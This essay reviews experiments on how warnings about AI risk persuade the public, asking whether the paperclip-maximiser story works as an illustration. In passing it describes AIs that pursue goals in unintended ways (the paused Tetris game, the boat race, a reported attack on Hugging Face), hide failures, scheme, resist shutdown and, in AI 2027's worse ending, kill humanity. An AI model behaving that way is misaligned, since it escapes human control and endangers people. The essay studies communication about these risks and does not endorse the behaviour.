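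Coxon's warning spread anyway. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026) reported that AI researchers had never before alarmed so many people so quickly. Coxon had described what his colleagues believed and what he had decided to do about it, but no particular catastrophe. That suggests people will pay attention to a warning without a specific scenario if the person giving it has something to lose. But the Hugging Face attack had already made the news, and a network of AI safety groups quickly spread his statements, so nobody can say how much his own words contributed to the alarm.

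*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, instead tells the whole story. It follows a fictional company whose AIs do more and more of the work of building their successors, and it has two endings. In the worse one, the AIs kill everyone. They also create humanlike creatures that sit in offices and excitedly approve of everything, because this satisfies a drive left over from training.

Those creatures serve the same purpose as the paperclips, and in one respect they serve it better. No one would ask for them, but a reader can guess why the AI would make them, because people had trained it by approving of its work. Unfortunately, they are at least as silly as a planet of paperclip factories.

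The detail also gives critics more to attack. One reader asked why an AI that wanted something like people would kill the real ones, when keeping them would be easier than making imitations. An author replied that the team was very uncertain about what goals AIs would have. The reply was honest, but a story with named machines and dated events doesn't convey that uncertainty.

Readers can compare *AI 2027* with what happens. Alexander thinks the Hugging Face attack fits its prediction that training on tasks would lead agents to pursue success in ways nobody intended. But he is not a neutral judge of his own scenario, and a prediction that broad would fit many incidents. The year in the title is a stricter test, and the paperclip example has no date to check. If 2027 passes without a disaster, critics will say the scenario was wrong.

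## What have experiments on AI risk messages found?

No published experiment seems to have compared the paperclip story with another story that makes the same argument. Researchers have instead compared whole essays, arguments, themes and pieces of evidence. They have found that reading or hearing about AI risk usually makes people somewhat more worried, but their results are only weak evidence about which illustration a speaker should use.

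### Can one text change anyone's mind?

In 2016, Scott Alexander tested whether essays about AI risk persuade people, using readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. As he reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, he assigned each reader one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk. The fifth, a placebo by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about a tenth of readers were fairly sure who had written theirs.

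Readers' concern about AI risk rose by about 0.5 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. People who read about AI ended up more concerned than the placebo group, and the difference was statistically significant. About two thirds of the effect remained a month later.

According to a commenter, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 took the follow-up, so 35 percent did not return. If people whose worry had faded were less likely to return, the effect would seem to last longer than it did. Another commenter suspected that some readers had raised their scores out of politeness to a writer they liked. Alexander had asked only half of the readers for a rating beforehand, so the rest had no earlier score to raise, and both halves changed in the same way. But a reader who wanted to please him could still have chosen a high score.

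Readers of Slate Star Codex were also an unusual audience. Only about 2 percent had never heard of the debate over AI risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who are new to it. The 38 percent who knew only a little about it became 0.8 points more concerned, which wasn't clearly different from the average.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied people closer to the general public. They surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read something about AI. Ninety-seven read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, including a passage that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons, and their views shifted substantially.

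The researchers included that group to check that the experiment could detect a change. They mainly wanted to know whether humanlike language affects what people think of AI. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, with phrases such as "how they think" either left in or edited out. The wording made little or no difference to their views of AI.

People who defend the paperclip example value it partly because its machine has no human motives. Hou and colleagues did not test the effect of such motives, since neither version of their explanations gave the AI a motive for doing harm. But when they asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, those who had read the warning used more humanlike language. A warning about AI may therefore encourage people to think of it as a person. An experiment could measure whether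 the paperclip story does this less than other warnings.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three larger experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, published in PNAS in 2025. They used news headlines, which is how many people first come across the paperclip example. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems, although participants were still much more worried about the present problems.

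### An hour with Nate Soares

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end.

In surveys before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

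This change was smaller than it sounds. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from one range (40 to 60 percent) to the next (60 to 80 percent). Most people (61 percent) gave the same answer both times, and the mean rose by only about six percentage points.

Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate afterwards and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. These groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, but you would expect this pattern if experts had already heard the arguments.

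The survey had no control group, and people who attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical. Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book and the survey, and was president of MIRI, which campaigns on this issue. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to give higher estimates after the talk, even though the survey was anonymous.

### Does it matter which text they read?

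One of the four essays Alexander tested, Lyle Cantor's "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI", included the paperclip story. He found no significant difference between the essays in how much they persuaded people at first. Over the following month, readers of Cantor's essay lost more of their added concern than readers of the other essays did, but Alexander attributed this to noise.

The essays differed in almost every way, so any effect of the paperclips can't be separated from the effects of length and style. Cantor said that his essay was about a fifth as long as the others, and several readers found it dry and academic. The results therefore can't show whether paperclips work better or worse than Turry, the example in the essay from Tim Urban's series on Wait But Why.

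The experiment could also have missed a fairly large difference. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*<sup>2</sup>

people in each group. Here *d* is the size of the difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. Alexander had about 725 people per essay, enough to detect a *d* of about 0.15. If the standard deviation was two points, which is a guess, that would be 0.3 points on his scale. The essays raised concern by only about 0.5 points in total, so one could have been much better than another without his being able to tell.

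A much smaller study came closer to comparing illustrations. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people in the United States one of four short texts, with 25 people reading each. He then asked whether the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for regulating AI, and scored the answers from −1 (less) to 3 (much more).

| Text | Main content | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
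|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Surveys of researchers and an open letter | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Literal goals | A genie, King Midas, the boat race, and an AI that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| A child's company | An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Gradual loss of control | Companies fix the failures they can see while AIs get better at hiding the rest | 1.88 | 2.04 |

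The text about literal goals did not mention paperclips, but its argument was similar. It described an AI that, while designing a nuclear power plant, would seek more computing power and try to avoid shutdown. This text increased concern the least, while the story about gradual loss of control increased it the most.

These differences could easily be due to chance. The largest gap in concern was 0.64 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Wilson had 25 people per group and would have needed at least 46 to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size. Twenty of his 100 participants were friends and family. No group read an unrelated text for comparison, and the questions offered three ways to answer "more" but only one way to answer "less". Wilson presents the comparison between texts as preliminary. He also says he wants to build a mass movement for AI safety.

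The texts also differed in more than their illustrations. The story about gradual loss of control included a debate between someone who wanted to release a powerful AI and someone who wanted to wait. It may have increased support for regulation because it discussed regulation, not because it was a better story. The text about the child compared the adults who apply for the job to AIs that are honest, eager for approval or secretly scheming. This comparison explains why good behavior in a test might not last, a problem that the King Midas story doesn't illustrate.

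### Ten arguments and some music

People can find an argument compelling without being persuaded by it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports four polls from 2024, with about 570 participants. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and then estimated it again.

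In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percent. Ten of the eleven texts argued that AI was dangerous. The other was introduced in the same way but said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling.

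A speaker therefore can't judge the paperclip example by asking listeners whether they found it compelling. They might enjoy it without becoming more worried, or complain about it and still change their minds.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people using dangerous tools or changing the world too quickly. Arguments about dangerous new agents, like the one the paperclip example illustrates, did less well. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents the closest argument to the paperclip example in abstract terms, as the claim that people will build AIs that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the AIs competent enough to get their way. A story might have made this argument easier to accept, or it might have made people laugh at it.

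The argument from expert opinion did worst. People read that experts gave human extinction a substantial chance, such as 5 percent. A commenter pointed out that this figure might have lowered some people's estimates. The average estimate before reading was 24 percent, so 5 percent may have sounded reassuring.

Counterarguments had a much larger effect than the choice of argument. In an early round with 40 people, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When the pollsters removed the objections, estimates rose slightly overall. People who hear the paperclip example often think of an objection themselves, such as that a clever machine would know better. Those objections might lower estimates too, though nobody has tested this.

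AI Impacts describes the work as "small and scrappy". People's answers also depended on whether they used a slider, clicked a button or typed a number, so little can be concluded from small differences between arguments.

### Which doubts would paperclips answer?

An illustration can persuade people only if it addresses something they doubt. Alexander asked his readers to rate several steps in the case for AI risk, again from 1 to 10.

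| How likely is it that ... | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within a year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

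The paperclip example mainly helps with the question about hostility, where a "hostile" machine need not bear any malice. These readers were already more willing to believe in a hostile superintelligence than in human-level AI this century. Even a very good explanation of an AI's goals would not have addressed their doubts about timing.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities sorted the explanations of 342 people in the United States who disagreed with the statement. Some people gave more than one reason.

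| Reason for disagreeing | Share | Would the paperclip story help? |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | No |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Perhaps, if they can't see why it would |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | No |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | Perhaps, if the speaker explains why a machine would resist shutdown |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | No |
| AI is not capable of harm, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% | Perhaps, since the machine needs no feelings |
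| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | No, and it might make things worse |

Some of these people gave reasons that the paperclip story directly counters. One thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because it doesn't "experience actual emotion". Another did not understand why people couldn't just shut off the computer. But people who thought AI would stay under control or was incapable of harm made up at most 14 percent of those who disagreed. Many more thought the danger was too distant or that something else mattered more.

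Only about ten of the 342 people mentioned science fiction. All 342 were responding to one sober sentence that didn't mention paperclips, so we can't tell how many would have mentioned science fiction after hearing the paperclip example, or conclude that worries about sounding absurd are exaggerated.

The sentence also seems to have influenced people's objections. Many complained that AI was not as serious as nuclear war or a pandemic. A different comparison might have produced different complaints, just as the paperclip example leads people to ask why a clever machine would want paperclips. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons for objecting, so answering the reason they give might not change their minds.

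*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This might mean that explaining the subject would worry them more, or that people who are already worried are more likely to study it. The survey's author noted that nobody had good data on which arguments and scenarios experts find most plausible.

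### How two readers took the paperclips

The comments under Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, Alexander's original invitation to the experiment, contain two opposite complaints about the paperclip story. One reader found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine intelligent if it wanted to turn the universe into paperclips, and thought the idea required some very deep assumptions about intelligence and self-consciousness that the essay hadn't justified.

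Someone replied that until the machine had defeated us, it would study manufacturing, commerce, psychology and politics instead of thinking about paperclips, because it would need all four to make more paperclips later. Another commenter compared this to chess, in which a good player spends most of the game strengthening their position instead of rushing for checkmate. The first reader found the explanation helpful, then asked why anyone would need a superintelligence to make paperclips when an efficient automated factory would do.

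Another reader had the opposite complaint about Cantor's essay. Cantor told the paperclip story, admitted that it might seem silly, and suggested that readers would expect the machine to realise that paperclips were a waste of resources. This reader, who had grown up with science fiction, did not expect that, felt patronised, and stopped reading at that point.

Cantor replied that he had assumed most readers would think an AI couldn't have such a stupid goal, so he raised the objection to answer it. He accepted that telling people what they think could put them off. But he suggested that the passage might have worked better on readers who did have the objection, and the first complaint shows that such readers exist.

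These are only two people, and the first did not say which essay they had read. But their complaints suggest that how well the paperclip story works may depend on what the speaker says next. A speaker can wait to see whether the listener objects to the goal. A writer has to guess whether readers will object, and could answer the objection under a separate question that readers can skip.

### Extinction against jobs and children

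Some campaigners want to know whether to talk about extinction at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

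This method ranks messages well, but it doesn't show whether the lower-ranked message would work on its own. Suppose 60 of every 100 people would sign a petition after reading about jobs, and 50 would sign after reading about extinction. The extinction message would rank lower, even though it could persuade half of its readers. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are consistent with this, since headlines about catastrophe increased concern about it even though people worried more about immediate harms.

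Trippenbach and colleagues also measured which message people preferred, not whether they later signed anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them to politics, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling message might therefore not lead to the most action.

The researchers concluded that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation. However, people disliked one mental health message so much that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. It read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People chose the other two mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. With only three messages per theme, a different example of existential risk might also have changed that theme's score, though we don't know by how much.

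The therapist message was a miniature story and it failed, but another experiment gives some evidence in favor of stories. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that stories about identifiable victims raised concern about AI slightly more than stories about statistical victims. Participants found the stories about identifiable victims more vivid, which accounted for about two thirds of the difference. The whole difference was only 0.06 on the measure of concern, so vividness had little effect even there. The paperclip story is also vivid, but its victims are all of humanity rather than identifiable people.

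Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about existential risk perform poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate rapid growth, and find it hard to engage with events unlike anything in their own lives. All three problems seem to apply to the paperclip story. But the researchers admit that they took these explanations from studies of other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

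Trippenbach and Scala also have an interest in the answer, because they work for the Seismic Foundation and argue in the paper for mobilising the public to demand regulation. They hope that laws prompted by everyday harms will also reduce the risk of catastrophe, for example by requiring companies to test AI systems before releasing them. They accept that campaigners might instead get only minor rules, such as age limits on chatbots.

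### A real incident in the script

The best evidence for using a real incident comes from focus groups in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they are reacting to what they hear.

In July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. People who had seen similar warnings as fearmongering now found catastrophe plausible. Most of them had not known about the attack, and many were horrified.

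Engagious altered other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident doesn't fully explain the change. The new version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't worked well, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made people more receptive. The summary gives no sample size or sponsor, and focus groups can't show how common a reaction is among the public.

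Participants in August mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films and television shows, but they still took the danger seriously. This gives some support to people who think speakers should stop denying the resemblance to science fiction. However, the participants had just heard about a real attack, and a speaker who acknowledges that the paperclip story sounds like science fiction can't draw similar evidence from the story.

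The July groups also supported the six policies Engagious described, including government testing and compulsory kill switches, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. If that is true more widely, a campaigner who only wants those policies may not need to illustrate extinction, with paperclips or anything else.

### Looking for whatever frightens people

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, objects to this kind of testing. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely believe AI may cause extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. But he is concerned about organisations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI".

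Ng was responding to a large study by a British group, which he did not name. He concluded that warnings about extinction had largely failed and that campaigners would now talk about warfare, the environment, jobs and children instead. He considers these serious subjects but thinks one-sided claims about them will lead to bad laws. He compares this to nuclear power. He says oil companies spent years encouraging fear of it, and that the resulting air pollution from other fuels caused millions of premature deaths.

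His criticism also applies to Trippenbach and colleagues. They write that they were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", yet they recommend that campaigners start with harms to jobs and children. A listener who later learned that a campaigner was mainly worried about extinction might feel deceived. The researchers could reply that those harms are real too, and that a politician who wants to reduce air pollution for several reasons may start with the one voters care about most. That reply is fair only if the campaigner believes the claims about jobs and children and would defend them on their own merits.

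Ng has an interest in the debate, since his company teaches people to use AI and he supports a federal law that would stop states from limiting its development. But his objection doesn't depend on his motives. If a study measures only alarm, the message that alarms people most could be exaggerated or false, and readers couldn't tell from the results.

### The comparison that is missing

His objection applies much less to a study that measures whether people understand an argument correctly. Settling the dispute over paperclips also requires that kind of study, and none of the researchers changed only the illustration.

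| Research | What differed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | Whole essays | Concern about AI risk |
| AI Impacts | Arguments | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
| Wilson | Short texts with different arguments | How much people said their views had changed |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Themes, and messages within them | Which messages people preferred |
| Engagious | Evidence, and other parts of the script | Reactions in focus groups |
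| Hou and colleagues | Humanlike wording, plus a separate warning | Views of AI before and after reading |

If extinction is an unpopular theme, any illustration of it may do badly, so the theme's poor score is not evidence against the paperclip example in particular. The Hugging Face incident may have persuaded people because it really happened, so the focus groups don't show whether an imaginary coffee robot would do better than an imaginary paperclip maximiser.

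Researchers could compare the paperclip example with other stories by writing a one-page explanation of AI risk and changing a single paragraph. One group would read about paperclips, another about King Midas, a third about Turry and a fourth about Hugging Face, and a fifth would read no story. The rest of the page would have to cover whatever each story leaves out, such as why the machine resists shutdown. It would also help to test two versions of the paperclip story, one in which somebody orders the paperclips and one in which training produces a goal that nobody chose.

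The researchers could then ask participants whether a better instruction would have prevented the disaster. The answers would show what they thought the story meant. The researchers could also ask how likely participants think a very capable AI with the wrong goal would be to destroy humanity, offer them a petition to sign, and ask them a week later to retell what they had read.

The groups would need to be large, because changing one paragraph will probably have a smaller effect than changing a whole essay. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people per group, or 9,600 for all six versions. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for their experiments on headlines.
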